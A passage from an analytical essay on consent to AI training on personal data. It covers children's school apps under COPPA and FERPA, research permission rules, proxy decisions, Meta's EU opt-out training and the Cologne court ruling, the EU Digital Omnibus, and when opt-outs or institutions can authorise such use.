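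Insurance is a poor comparison because a driver can usually choose between insurers, whereas a parent gets whichever app the school has picked. But the judges did identify the key fact, which is whether a child can attend the class without using the software. A family that stays on the app has made something like a choice if the teacher offers a worksheet that counts for the same mark, but not if the grade depends on the app.

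A parent in the second situation has a good claim under Wertheimer and Miller's test that her agreement is invalid. The state owes her daughter an education, so a school that makes lessons depend on a training licence threatens to withhold something the child is entitled to. The ruling doesn't decide whether the agreement is valid, because it concerns arbitration and is not a binding precedent.

### What the new rule says about training

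The FTC amended its regulations in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company now needs separate consent from a parent before it discloses a child's personal information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In its commentary, the FTC explained that a disclosure is integral if it is necessary to provide what the customer asked for, and that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral.

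If the writing app wants to sell the girl's stories to a chatbot developer, it must therefore ask her parent specifically about the sale, and it can't shut her out of the app if the parent says no. The Commission removed a sentence saying this from its draft, but only because it considered such conditions already forbidden. It also said that consent obtained by misleading, manipulating or coercing parents won't count.

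Parents get much less protection if the app's own company does the training, because the separate consent requirement covers only disclosures to others. A company seems able to ask for consent to the lesson and its own training in a single request, provided it tells parents how it intends to use the data. The rule forbids a company to demand more information than an activity needs, even with a parent's consent. That limit does little here because the activity is writing a story, and the story is what the company wants to train on.

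The limits on keeping data have a similar gap. A company may keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the purposes it was collected for, and never indefinitely. The draft had added "and not for a secondary purpose". When an advertising trade group asked whether improving a product would be a secondary purpose, the Commission dropped the phrase. It explained that a company may have several purposes, including improving its service, if it discloses them and a deletion date. The company might delete a child's story on time but keep using a model trained on it.

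The rule is stricter about some voice recordings. A company that lacks parental consent may record a child's voice to respond to her request, but it must delete the recording immediately and cannot use it for anything else, including AI training.

A company might also avoid the disclosure rule by removing names, since disclosure means releasing information in identifiable form. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told the FTC that most, if not all, children's data used for machine learning should be de-identified and aggregated. These measures protect privacy but, as with the university essays, don't answer an objection to the use itself. None of these rules covers the girl's fourteen-year-old brother, who is too old for COPPA and may be using the same app.

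### What the Commission left undecided about schools

In 2024 the FTC proposed writing the school's role into its children's privacy rule. The proposals would have stopped education companies from using children's school data commercially and let them get consent from schools instead of parents in some circumstances, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Kids’ Privacy Rule Update Leaves EdTech, Students in Limbo* (2025). The Commission dropped both from the final rule, saying it wanted to avoid conflict with the Department of Education's planned changes to the law on student records. The privacy group PIPC called this reason "a flimsy excuse" in *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts*.

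So the older guidance still applies. K-12 Dive explains that districts may consent in place of parents if companies use the data solely for education. Whether training an AI model counts as education is unclear. The maker of a reading app could argue that a better model will teach children better, but the developer of a general chatbot would have a hard time making that case.

The guidance may not last. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) expresses "substantial reservations" about the idea that schools can consent for parents at all. Ferguson found nothing in COPPA that limits parents' rights when their children go online at school. He later became the FTC's chairman, but the Commission kept the guidance when it published the new rule.

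Schools have another way to share pupils' data without asking parents. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, the law on student records, generally requires a parent's consent before a school discloses personal information from those records. But the law has 16 exceptions, according to Cody Venzke's written testimony to a House committee. One allows disclosure to "school officials", who don't have to be school staff.

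The federal actions that followed in 2026 mostly concerned other problems. In February the FTC said it would not pursue companies for collecting children's data without parental consent if they collect it only to verify ages (Bloomberg Government's *FTC Won’t Bring Privacy Cases Over Age Verification Tech* (2026)). In June it ordered an education company to tighten its security after a breach exposed the data of more than 10.1 million students (Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026)).

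The Department of Education took a stricter view of consent in August, though only for surveys. Schools must now get written consent from parents before asking children about eight protected subjects, and letting parents opt out isn't enough, according to *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools* (Ellerson Ng, 2026). The protected subjects include religion and family income, and a child could easily mention either one in a story for the writing app.

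### What a researcher would have to ask

Under subpart D of the US federal research regulations, parents give "permission" rather than "consent" for a child to take part in a study. Children give "assent", which means actively agreeing, not just failing to object. The review board decides whether the children are old enough to be asked. It can also excuse researchers from asking in some cases, such as when a study offers an important treatment that a sick child can't get elsewhere.

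What parents may permit depends on the risk and on whether the child herself stands to benefit:

| Risk to the child | Benefit to the child | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Not required | The child's assent and usually one parent's permission |
| More than minimal | Likely enough to justify the risk | The same, and the study must be at least as good for her as the alternatives |
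| Slightly more than minimal | None | Normally both parents' permission, and the study must promise vital knowledge about a disorder or condition she has |
| Any other study | Not enough to fit the rows above | Approval from the health secretary after expert and public consultation, for a serious problem affecting children |

Training on ordinary schoolwork would probably fall in the first row. Even there, a researcher would normally have to ask both the parent and the child, whereas COPPA doesn't require anyone to ask the child. A ten-year-old could understand "Can a company use your story to teach a computer to write?" more easily than most descriptions of a vaccine trial. Her answer would mean more if someone other than her teacher asked.

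Suppose the company instead wanted to train on pupils' conversations with a counselling chatbot. A leak could seriously harm a child, so a board might well decide that the risk was more than minimal. If the child wouldn't benefit from the training, her parents' permission would no longer be enough on its own, even though they could offer their own therapy transcripts. A commercial product would be unlikely to meet the other conditions.

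This is the biggest difference from COPPA, which mainly regulates how companies ask parents for consent. The law puts a few limits on what a company may do after a parent agrees, such as the ban on keeping data forever, but it has no general rule that some uses are too risky for a parent to approve.

The research rules exempt many studies of normal teaching methods, so a researcher who compares two ways of teaching fractions may not need parental permission. The exemption makes sense because the children would be learning fractions anyway. It would be hard to justify applying it to training a product for sale.

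### Two ways to decide for someone else

Ethicists and courts use two main standards for decisions made on another person's behalf. Under the best interests standard, the decision-maker chooses what is best for the person. Under substituted judgment, the decision-maker chooses what the person would have chosen. The two can conflict. If a woman with dementia refused blood transfusions on religious grounds all her life, a transfusion may be in her medical interest, but substituted judgment would rule it out.

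A ten-year-old gains almost nothing when a company trains a commercial model on her stories. The risk is usually small too, but the model might memorise a passage about her family, and she would live with the consequences for longer than an adult would. If her parents must always choose what is best for her, they should refuse consent.

Taken that literally, the standard would forbid many things that parents reasonably allow, such as letting a child join a harmless study of children's heights or spend her Saturday watching her brother play football. A more sensible version lets parents accept a trivial burden on the child for somebody else's benefit, as long as it doesn't seriously set back her interests. They could then permit training on her arithmetic answers, and perhaps on her stories if the company removed personal details.

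A school is less well placed to make this judgment. It may not know which stories are about a divorce or which child has a violent relative who is trying to find her. It also has to think about all its pupils, while the best interests standard is about the individual child. If a supplier offers a discount for the right to train, accepting may help the school as a whole but harm a particular child.

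Substituted judgment works badly for young children because they have few settled opinions to infer a decision from. A seven-year-old has none about AI companies. A sixteen-year-old may have a strong one, but then it is easier to ask her than to guess, and the same could be said of the teenagers in the Turnitin case. A parent could try to imagine what a younger child will think as an adult, but can't know whether the child will grow up to be indifferent or furious that a model learned from their school stories.

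That uncertainty favours refusing. If the parent refuses, her daughter can still give the stories to a developer when she turns eighteen, but she probably can't get them out of a model that has already been trained on them.

### The case for letting schools decide

Schools would struggle to ask every family about every app. A class of 25 that uses ten apps would need 250 consents, and COPPA requires companies to check that each one comes from a parent. The approved methods include a card payment, a quiz that a child couldn't pass, and matching the parent's face to an identity document. Many parents wouldn't respond, often because they were busy rather than because they objected. Their children would sit out the lesson or do a different one, and some teachers would stop using the apps.

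Parents aren't necessarily better judges than schools. PIPC points out that parents would have to evaluate complicated risks that schools now assess for them. A district can employ someone to read contracts and can bargain for better terms, as universities did with Turnitin. Parents already trust schools to choose textbooks and teachers, which affect children far more than a data licence does.

This is a convincing argument for letting schools authorise the data use that a lesson needs. A writing app has to receive a child's story to mark it, and requiring 25 signatures for that would be silly. But the argument doesn't extend to training, because the lesson works just as well without it. If the school refuses training for the whole class, no family has to fill in a form and no child misses anything. The company can then ask parents itself, outside the lesson, and do the work of finding out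 who is willing.

A better objection is that some training would help the pupils themselves. An app that checks children's reading aloud may make more mistakes with those who have a stammer or an unfamiliar accent. If only a few enthusiastic families agree to training, the recordings may come mostly from children whose speech the app already handles well. As with Meta's employees, the company could pay to recruit the missing groups. That would cost more than using every classroom recording, but a child could still have her reading lesson without contributing to training.

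In *Can EdTech Vendors Force Parents into Arbitration?*, Goldman proposes protecting children through a law that would make individual parental consents unnecessary but hold education companies to onerous minimum standards. He thinks some states might pass such a law, but Congress wouldn't.

Teachers' unions have started to get similar commitments by contract. Anthropic signed a binding agreement with the American Federation of Teachers and its New York branch in November 2026, two months after Microsoft signed up to the same standard (Modan (2026), in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*). The agreement applies to Anthropic's existing contracts with school districts. It allows the company to use student data only for authorised educational purposes and lets schools control when the data is deleted. Parents didn't negotiate the agreement, but they lose nothing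 by it. The weak point is again the word "educational", which a company could stretch to cover improving its classroom product. A district that doesn't want its pupils' work used for training should put that in the contract.

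## Meta's use of European users' posts with a right to object

On 27 May 2025, Meta began training its AI models on posts that adults in the European Union had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram. Meta didn't ask for their consent. Users could object by filling in a form, and Meta could use the public posts of anyone who didn't.

Meta did not claim that anyone had consented to the use of European users' posts, whereas with the children's writing app somebody at least claimed to have given permission. Meta relied on legitimate interests, the European legal ground that requires no consent but gives people a right to object. The main dispute is over how much a right to object can justify when most people never use it.

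### From the first plan to the launch

Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, about its plan to train AI on European users' posts in March 2024. On 10 June it announced that training would start on 26 June. According to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*, Meta wanted its Llama models to reflect the "languages, geography and cultural references" of its European users. The Vienna privacy group noyb, led by the activist Max Schrems, had already complained to 11 national regulators. The Irish regulator raised concerns too, and Meta postponed the training.

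In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models and personal data, which the Board adopted in December as Opinion 28/2024. Meta then produced a revised plan with a right to object and a process for removing some identifying details from the posts. The Irish regulator did not forbid the new plan, but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked.

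Meta announced the relaunch on 14 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would use public posts and comments, as well as the questions people asked its chatbot. The public material included profile pictures, photos, videos, Marketplace reviews and activity in public groups. Some Facebook accounts were well over a decade old, and Meta told users by email that the material included everything they had shared publicly since creating their accounts.

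A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from using the public posts. The Hamburg data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) opened urgent proceedings and, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), intended to keep German users' data out of the training for at least three months. The Cologne court refused the injunction on 23 May, and Meta began the training four days later. HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) told users where to find the objection form.

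### Why Meta didn't ask for consent

Relying on legitimate interests let Meta use the posts of everyone who ignored the email. An opt-in would have given it far less data, because those users would have been counted as refusing. Users who consented could also have withdrawn their consent later.

People's dependence on Meta's networks doesn't by itself make their consent invalid. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), after Germany's competition authority challenged how Meta combined data about its users. The court held that a dominant company's users can still consent freely, but that dominance is an important factor because it may leave them without a real choice. The company has to prove that their consent was free. Users must be able to refuse data uses that the service doesn't need without giving up the service altogether. If necessary,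 the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version without those uses.

Meta could have met that standard for AI training fairly easily. Facebook can work as a social network without training a model on users' comments, so Meta could have asked users a yes-or-no question and left their accounts unchanged whatever they answered. It could have included the question in the notices it was already sending in its apps and by email. Meta's dominance would have made consent invalid only if users had to consent to keep their accounts. Meta's difficulty with asking for consent was that many users would have refused or not answered.

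In the same ruling, the Court of Justice held that Facebook's users could not reasonably expect it to personalise advertising with their data without consent, and that the users' interests therefore outweighed Meta's. This is a second problem for Meta, because if legitimate interests couldn't support the advertising that pays for the service, it isn't obvious why they should support training a general AI model. Meta's best reply is that the advertising case concerned detailed profiles, built partly from what people did on other websites, while the training used things they had chosen to publish.

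### The three-step test

The Cologne court applied the Court of Justice's test for legitimate interests, which the Board also applied to AI in Opinion 28/2024. The company must have a legitimate interest, it must need the data to pursue it, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest.

Meta had little trouble with the first step, because commercial interests count and it had described a real product, a chatbot that understood regional customs and could help plan a holiday or draft a text.

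At the second step, Verbraucherzentrale NRW argued that Meta could train on artificial or anonymised data, or only on people's conversations with the chatbot. Meta had the burden of proof, but in urgent proceedings it only had to show that its account was more likely true than not. The judges had no doubt that Meta needed a great deal of data, and thought it at least more likely than not that it needed these posts to learn regional habits. They found no sufficiently reliable substitute. Their reasoning is plausible for slang and local jokes but less convincing as a reason to take every public photo since 2008. The Hamburg commissioner accepted the need in principle but doubted that it covered things like number plates and credit card numbers.

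The third step depended on when someone had posted. Public posts were already open to anyone, including search engines, so training was unlikely to expose secrets. For posts since 26 June 2024, the judges also thought users should have expected the training, because Meta had announced it, even though it then postponed it. They found no such expectation for older posts, because most people had not heard of AI training when they wrote them, and a standalone model goes well beyond the product improvements users might anticipate. Forbrukerrådet (2025), Norway's consumer council, had made the same point in a letter to Meta. The Hamburg commissioner would have put the dividing line almost a year later, at 27 May 2025.

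So the court accepted that, for many years of posts, users had no reason to expect what Meta was doing. It let Meta go ahead largely because those users could object. They had about six weeks before the training began, the notices were clear enough for an average user, and the form was simple. The judges admitted that few people could assess the technical questions, but said that anyone in doubt was free to object.

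That reply assumes that a person in doubt will act. Someone who doesn't understand a notice may instead close it, which is why European law doesn't accept inactivity as consent. The court could say that it treated inactivity only as a failure to use a protection, not as consent. But the protection then has to work for the people who needed it, including those who never read the email.

The court also noted that EU lawmakers want Europe to lead in trustworthy AI, and counted this in favour of Meta's interest. The consumer organisation invoked the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms to combine personal data from two of their core services without consent. Facebook and Instagram are two such services, and their posts were going into one training set. The judges rejected this argument because they read the ban as covering only deliberate links between one person's data on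 both services, such as a joint profile. They acknowledged that some German scholars disagreed, and they could not refer the question to the Court of Justice in urgent proceedings. If the ban had applied, Meta would have needed consent.

The ruling was a provisional assessment made in eleven days. It shows that Meta's position was defensible, but it doesn't settle the law for Europe.

### What a late objection can do

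Forbrukerrådet complained that Meta had set a deadline of 27 May for objections, although the law lets people object at any time. According to the HmbBfDI, registered users can object at any time. However, an objection had to be made before 27 May to keep a person's posts out of the first round of training, and a later one could affect only later training.

Meta told the Cologne court that it would leave such posts out of future training, and the judges expected the information to fade as a result. That may well happen with the chatbot inside WhatsApp, where Meta can replace one model with the next. But if Meta offers a model for download, as it did with earlier versions of Llama, it can't recall the copies. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) calls the right to object "largely theoretical" once a model has been trained on the data. That is right about the existing model, but too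 strong for a company that keeps training new ones.

### Could people just leave?

Nobody has to use a social network, and people who post publicly on Facebook have chosen their audience. Users who want to keep their accounts can hide all their old Facebook posts from the public with a single setting, or make their whole Instagram account private. Someone who cares strongly about AI training therefore has several ways to avoid it, and a defender of Meta could fairly say that none of them is as serious as losing a job.

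Some people, though, would lose a lot by leaving. A woman who moved abroad at twenty may have no other way of reaching her school friends. A photographer may get most of her bookings from strangers who find her public pictures, which they couldn't do if she made her account private. If they left, both would also lose years of messages and photos, or have to spend a weekend moving them elsewhere. The Cologne judges accepted that going private would be a considerable restriction for some users, and possibly an unreasonable one.

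Ordinary users could refuse without leaving Meta's platforms. Filling in the form took a few minutes, and a user who did so kept her friends, customers and photos. Her position is quite unlike that of the woman who must accept training on her voice messages or lose the messaging service. Meta didn't threaten her, and she had an acceptable alternative. If she knew about the form, understood it and chose not to use it, she has no complaint under either of the main accounts of coercion.

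The court noted that accounts belonging to schools, nurseries, companies and fan pages have no right to object. Suppose the photographer runs her studio through a business page that contains her name, her face and ten years of comments. If she can't object for that page, she can keep her material out of the training only by hiding it from customers. The argument that nobody has to use a social network doesn't resolve this problem.

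### What silence shows

A user who didn't object may have been happy to help. She may also have been indifferent, missed the notice, meant to object and forgotten, or assumed that Meta would use her posts anyway. Meta can't tell these users apart, because all it knows is that none of them objected.

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. When people had to opt in, 42 percent agreed. When they had to opt out, 82 percent stayed in. When they had to choose without a default, 79 percent agreed. Switching from opt-in to opt-out raised the share of donors by 40 points and brought it much closer to what people chose without a default.

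This can be read as support for Meta's opt-out if most users are willing to have their posts used for AI training, since the default would then match what most of them want. Most people in that experiment were willing to donate their organs, but willingness to contribute to AI training has to be established separately.

In August 2025, noyb (2025) published a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany that it had commissioned from the Gallup Institute. Almost 75 percent had heard of Meta's plans, but only 7 percent wanted Meta to use their data for AI. noyb was campaigning against the training, so it had an interest in the result. The 7 percent figure also doesn't show how many would have agreed if asked, because someone can accept a use without wanting it.

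Three quarters of users had heard of the plans, which is a respectable result for a notice about data processing and partly supports Meta. The other quarter had not, so their silence is not evidence of what they thought.

Suppose, to begin with, that out of 1,000 users only the 70 who want the training accept it. If one in five of the 930 unwilling users objects (an invented figure), 186 people object and 744 unwilling people stay silent. With the 70 willing users, there are 814 silent users, of whom 8.6 percent agree to the training.

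In general, if *w* is the share of users who accept the training and *q* is the share of unwilling users who object, and no willing user objects, then:

share of silent users who agree = *w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *q*))

The result is very sensitive to both numbers:

| Users who accept the training | If 20% of the unwilling object | If 90% of the unwilling object |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 8.6% of silent users agree | 42.9% |
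| 50% | 55.6% | 90.9% |
| 80% | 83.3% | 97.6% |

If many people don't mind either way, the middle row may be closer to the truth than the top one. Even then, if one in five of the unwilling users objected, almost half of the users who didn't object would still not have wanted their posts used.

Meta couldn't work out how many silent users agree by counting objections. In the first example, 186 of 1,000 users objected and 8.6 percent of the silent users agreed to the training. If half of all users agreed and 37.2 percent of the other half filled in the form, 186 would still object, but 61 percent of the silent users would agree. Meta would have to survey the silent users to find out.

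An easier form wouldn't help the quarter of users who hadn't heard of the plans. Suppose they feel the same about the training as everyone else, and that every unwilling user who had heard of it objected, which is very unlikely. About 233 unwilling users would still be silent because they didn't know about it, alongside the 70 who wanted the training, so only 23 percent of the silent users would want it.

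Meta can't describe users who didn't object as willing contributors, but none of this proves that the training was wrong. An organisation may have good reasons to use data without agreement, and Meta's legal argument doesn't require silence to mean agreement.

### How knowing about training changes what people do

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested what happens when people know that their behaviour will train a model. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. The researchers told some participants that their answers would train an AI to make proposals and told others nothing about training.

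Over five experiments, participants who knew about the training rejected more unfair offers. They gave up money to teach the AI to be fair, even when they wouldn't benefit from the training themselves. When some of them returned for another session and learned that their answers would no longer train anything, they still rejected unfair offers more often. The experiments varied what people knew, not whether they could refuse, so they don't show how asking for consent would change the data. The economists' study of workers' survey answers suggests that asking would change who contributes, since more people refused to sell their answers after learning about AI training.

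A developer might conclude that it should tell users as little as possible, since people behave more naturally when they don't know. Boult gave much the same reason for hiding his camera in Colorado. The argument has some force for future posts, because a user who knows that her comments will train a model might write fewer of them, or write them partly for the model. But it doesn't apply to old posts, which users had the least reason to expect Meta to use. Those posts are already written, so telling users about them can change only whether Meta gets them.

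As with Meta's employees, relying on volunteers could bias the data, but an opt-out also skews the sample because it loses the people who pay attention to privacy notices.

Requiring people to answer a notice avoids part of the problem. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would train on the chats of consumers who used its Claude chatbot, if their settings allowed it. Existing users saw a notice with a prominent button to accept the new terms and a smaller switch for training, which was already on. They eventually had to choose a setting to keep using Claude, but they could turn training off. The change applied to new chats and to old ones that users resumed.

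Anthropic's approach was better than Meta's in two respects. Every continuing user had at least seen a screen about training, and Anthropic left old chats alone unless someone reopened them. But people tell a chatbot things about their health or marriage that they would never post publicly, so it matters more to get their answer right. Clicking the large button to get back to work reveals little more about what a person wants than ignoring Meta's email. Anthropic would have learned far more about its users' wishes by offering two equally prominent buttons, with neither selected in advance.

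### People who appear in other people's posts

Suppose a woman has never had a Facebook account, and her sister publicly posts a photo of her in a hospital bed with a caption about her chemotherapy. The sister could protect the photo by objecting to the training, but if she doesn't, the woman has no account through which to object. Having an account would make little difference, because her own objection wouldn't cover her sister's posts.

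The Cologne judges recognised that a third person is protected only if the account holder objects or hides the post, so some of the people affected cannot prevent the use. They also accepted that photos of children would get into the data through adults' accounts, despite Meta's precautions. They still ruled for Meta, mainly because they thought the harm was slight. They reasoned that Meta removes some identifying details, and that a fact that occurs only once in an enormous training set will probably never appear in the model's output.

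That is a reasonable estimate of the privacy risk for most people, but it is less reassuring for someone who appears in hundreds of posts, such as a local teacher or the victim of a notorious crime. The right to object made little difference here, since the judges had relied on it to excuse the use of users' own older posts but reached the same result when it wasn't available.

The hospital photo is also a problem because European law generally forbids using health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that people have plainly made public themselves. The judges agreed that this couldn't apply to the woman, since her sister had posted the photo and nobody can waive that protection for somebody else. But they drew on a 2019 ruling about search engines to hold that the ban takes effect against Meta only when the affected person asks the company to remove her data,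 at least if Meta wasn't looking for health data in the first place.

The comparison with search engines is weak. If a search engine links to an embarrassing article about someone, she can find the link by searching for her name and ask for its removal. But she can't search Meta's training data for a photo she doesn't know exists, and by the time a model produces something about her illness, it has already learned that information. The judges knew that data can be deleted from a trained model only to a limited extent, and they left the question for full proceedings, where a court could refer it to the Court of Justice.

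Their strongest argument was that a strict reading of the ban might make it impossible to train large models on such material in Europe. Any large collection of posts will contain some health data, and Meta can't get consent from everyone who appears in the background of a photo. But the difficulty of asking strangers doesn't explain why Meta couldn't ask its own users, whom it had contacted anyway. It could also have reduced the problem by leaving out photos of people other than the account holder, or posts about somebody's illness. Software would miss some of these, but removing most of them would still have been better than waiting for people to request it.

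### The EU's plan to write training into the law

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One part would amend the GDPR to state that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests. The proposed safeguards included more transparency and an "unconditional right to object", according to a paper by the Council of the EU, where the national governments negotiate.

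The EDPB and the supervisor for the EU's own institutions thought the clause unnecessary. They pointed out in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* statement that Opinion 28/2024 already allows companies to rely on legitimate interests for AI in some cases. PPC Land reported that, if lawmakers kept the clause, the two authorities wanted it to mention the three-step test explicitly.

In April 2026, the national governments' working draft firmly opposed the clause. Agence Europe reported this under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October, the governments restored the clause in their agreed negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced as a simplification.

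noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the clause "digital expropriation" and says companies' interests would automatically prevail, even for data that people entered decades ago. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reads it more narrowly, saying that companies could rely on legitimate interests but the balancing test would remain because it is part of that legal ground. The narrower reading is safer for now, since the clause refers to the existing ground and doesn't replace it. But noyb still has reason to worry, because a regulator who wants to stop a company would have to argue that the company's interests fail the balancing test even though lawmakers wrote the clause to encourage that kind of use.

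noyb also lists Germany among the clause's supporters, although Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against the Council's position, along with Austria and Estonia. Both can be right. The vote was on the whole package, and Germany's objections included the rules on cookies and the protection of trade secrets.

The governments' version appears to weaken the right to object compared with the Commission's. It refers to the ordinary right in Article 21 of the GDPR, which Cornelißen says would apply to all AI processing whatever the legal ground. But under Article 21, a person normally has to object for reasons related to her particular situation, and the company may continue if it has compelling grounds that override hers. A user who doesn't want to help build a chatbot might not have a good enough reason, whereas the Commission's unconditional right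 would have let her refuse without giving one. As noyb points out, people already have the ordinary right, so referring to it adds no protection.

The new text could be an improvement for the woman in the hospital photo because it would require the company to act first, whereas the Cologne court left it to her to ask. Companies could have health data in their training sets only if it got there incidentally, and they would have to delete any they found. If deletion were technically impossible, they would have to stop the data from appearing in a model's output or reaching others.

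The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations with the governments can begin only after that.

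## When an opt-out, an institution or a proxy can authorize training

Most of Meta's European users could refuse more easily than almost anyone else in the cases so far, but Meta never asked for their agreement.

| Whose data | Who had a chance to agree | What refusal cost | Who set that cost | Could the service run without this use? | Who gained | What changed after objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
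| Prisoners and their relatives | Apparently nobody | Phone contact | The prison and Securus | Yes | Securus and its customers, perhaps also potential victims of crime | Nothing, as far as reports show |
| Meta's US employees | Nobody | The job, until June 2026 | Meta | Yes | Meta | A pause button and some exemptions, then suspension after a data exposure |
| xAI's tutors | Tutors who received the form | Possibly the job | xAI | Mostly | xAI | Nothing, as far as reports show |
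| Students using Turnitin | Each student, by clicking | A failed assignment | The school or university | Yes | Turnitin, and honest students if detection improves | No new licence before September 2027 |
| Michigan's volunteers | Each volunteer, for an earlier use | Little, for most | Nobody in particular | Yes | The reseller, if it had sold anything | The university stopped the offer |
| Students photographed in Colorado | Nobody | They had no chance to refuse | The researchers | Yes | The researchers and their funders | The dataset disappeared in 2019 and returned in 2024 |
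| Children using Edmodo | Teachers | Possibly the lesson | The school | Yes | Edmodo, through advertising | A federal order with strict conditions |
| Meta's European users | Nobody, but most could object | A few minutes | Meta | Yes | Meta | A delay of almost a year and a revised plan |

In nearly every row, the service could have run without the disputed use of the data. The tutors come closest to an exception because xAI hired them to produce training data, but xAI could have trained avatars without a perpetual licence to their likeness. So when people had a lot to lose by refusing, it was usually because somebody had made a service or job conditional on a use of data that it didn't require.

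Objections mostly worked when they came from someone the company needed or had to obey. Turnitin overrode individual students but gave way to universities, while a petition got Meta's employees little more than a pause button. Michigan is an exception, since one engineer's post stopped the sale, but the sums were small and the publicity embarrassing.

None of these objections is known to have removed anyone's data from a trained model. The order against Edmodo would require the company to delete models built on unauthorised data, but Edmodo had already left the American market.

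### An opt-out is a veto

Suppose a city bus company wants to plan better timetables by training a model on travel-card records. It already has the records, the model should help the passengers who made the journeys, and getting an answer from a million people would cost more than the project is worth. So it messages everyone, waits two months and leaves out the records of anyone who objects.

As with Facebook's users, the passengers' silence won't show that they agree, so the company needs another justification. It may have one even if the training infringes a right, because O'Neil thinks important work can sometimes override a weak right when asking for consent would delay the work.

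The opt-out is for passengers whose situation is unusual. A woman hiding from a violent former husband may not want her journeys in any model, however careful the company is. The company doesn't know her situation, and she can opt out without explaining it.

So an opt-out works as a veto over a use that needs another justification. For the veto to be worth much, four things should be true:

1. The organisation could defend the use to someone who never saw the notice.
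2. Most people see the notice before training starts and have time to respond.
3. Objecting costs nothing, requires no reason and stays hidden from anyone with power over the person.
4. The objection keeps the data out of every later model, and people who appear in someone else's data can object too.

Meta's form for European users did fairly well on the third condition, except for the accounts that couldn't use it. It did badly on the fourth, for example in the case of the woman whose sister posted the hospital photo. The exemption for Meta's employees failed the third condition because they had to apply to their employer for it.

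The veto is useful because training can be justified for most people without being justified for everyone. The bus company loses almost nothing if the woman leaves, while she may avoid a serious danger. But if the training isn't justified, an opt-out form doesn't make it acceptable to the people who missed the form.

The worse problem is that organisations may choose an opt-out because they expect people to refuse if asked. O'Neil's objection to skipping consent for that reason applies here. The bus company could find out whether passengers would refuse by asking a random sample of a few hundred. If most said no, it would have to explain why their refusal didn't matter, and better timetables are probably not a good enough reason.

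### What a proxy may give away

A proxy has to answer for someone else's interests, so they can't be as generous or careless with that person's property as the owner could be. For example, an adult can give all her savings to a donkey sanctuary, but if she develops dementia and her brother takes over her finances, he can't make the same gift just because he likes the cause.

O'Neil says that doctors can never justifiably impose a net risk on a patient to benefit others, apart from exceptional cases such as kidney donation. Doctors generally follow this principle. Researchers, however, sometimes impose such a risk on people who cannot consent, with a proxy's permission. AI training is closer to research than to medical treatment, because the person whose data it uses often gets nothing in return.

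A care home might want to train a speech model on its residents' conversations and ask the daughter of a man with advanced dementia to consent for him. If he spent his career recording dialects and gave recordings of his own voice to several archives, she has good evidence that he would have agreed. O'Neil sees nothing wrong with following a patient's earlier wishes as long as the patient doesn't object now.

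A daughter deciding for her father has much less to go on if he never expressed a view, and a young child's parent has even less. O'Neil is puzzled by how parents' consent could waive not only their own right to decide who experiments on their child but also the child's right not to bear risks for other people. Few people object to research on children when the risks are minor. But if it's unclear how parental permission works even then, it would be unwise to rely on it for anything riskier.

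A proxy should therefore permit only low-risk uses, know the person well and gain nothing by agreeing. The daughter would fail the last condition if the care home offered her a discount on its fees. Her father should also keep a veto. If the microphone distresses him, the home should turn it off even if his daughter has consented.

As with children who stammer, these limits could leave out people who need the technology. That is a good argument for a small study that is designed to help them and carefully protects the recordings, but not for letting the care home's supplier train whatever it likes.

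### What an institution may decide for its members

As with Turnitin, an institution that can refuse a licence on its members' behalf needs some further authority to grant one.

Members can give an institution authority over their records, for example by joining a patients' cooperative whose rules explain how it will use them. A legislature can also grant this authority, as when a law requires hospitals to report infectious diseases. Enrolling at a university gives the university much less authority over students' records, because people enrol to get a degree.

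An institution's decision also deserves less weight when the institution gains something its members don't. Many students don't expect such a conflict. *Students, Power, and Technology* (Sloane, Duus and Ross, 2025) describes research finding that they generally trust their universities with data and assume that universities, unlike companies, will look after them.

That trust is sometimes misplaced. In 2022 George Washington University apologised for monitoring the locations of students and staff without consent. Students at other universities may have to download the food delivery app Grubhub to spend their prepaid dining money, and the app shares data about their location and behaviour for advertising.

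Sloane and colleagues want each university to set up a student technology council, with members elected by students for two years. The council would advise on what technology the university buys, how the university uses it and what happens to the data. It would make at least one recommendation each semester and hold events such as town halls. The model is the German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises the federal government and parliament.

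This would be more than most students have now. Sloane and colleagues studied over 6,300 American universities and found that existing councils typically consisted of appointed volunteers who gave IT departments feedback as customers. State laws put students on public university boards in 42 states but give them a vote in only 27. Most boards that include students have only one student member.

Their case for the council rests partly on research suggesting that a varied group can make better decisions than a group of similar experts, because the experts know many of the same things. This is a good reason to consult students about Turnitin. They might know that a nursing assignment asks for reflections on a patient's death, which an administrator reading the licence might not think of.

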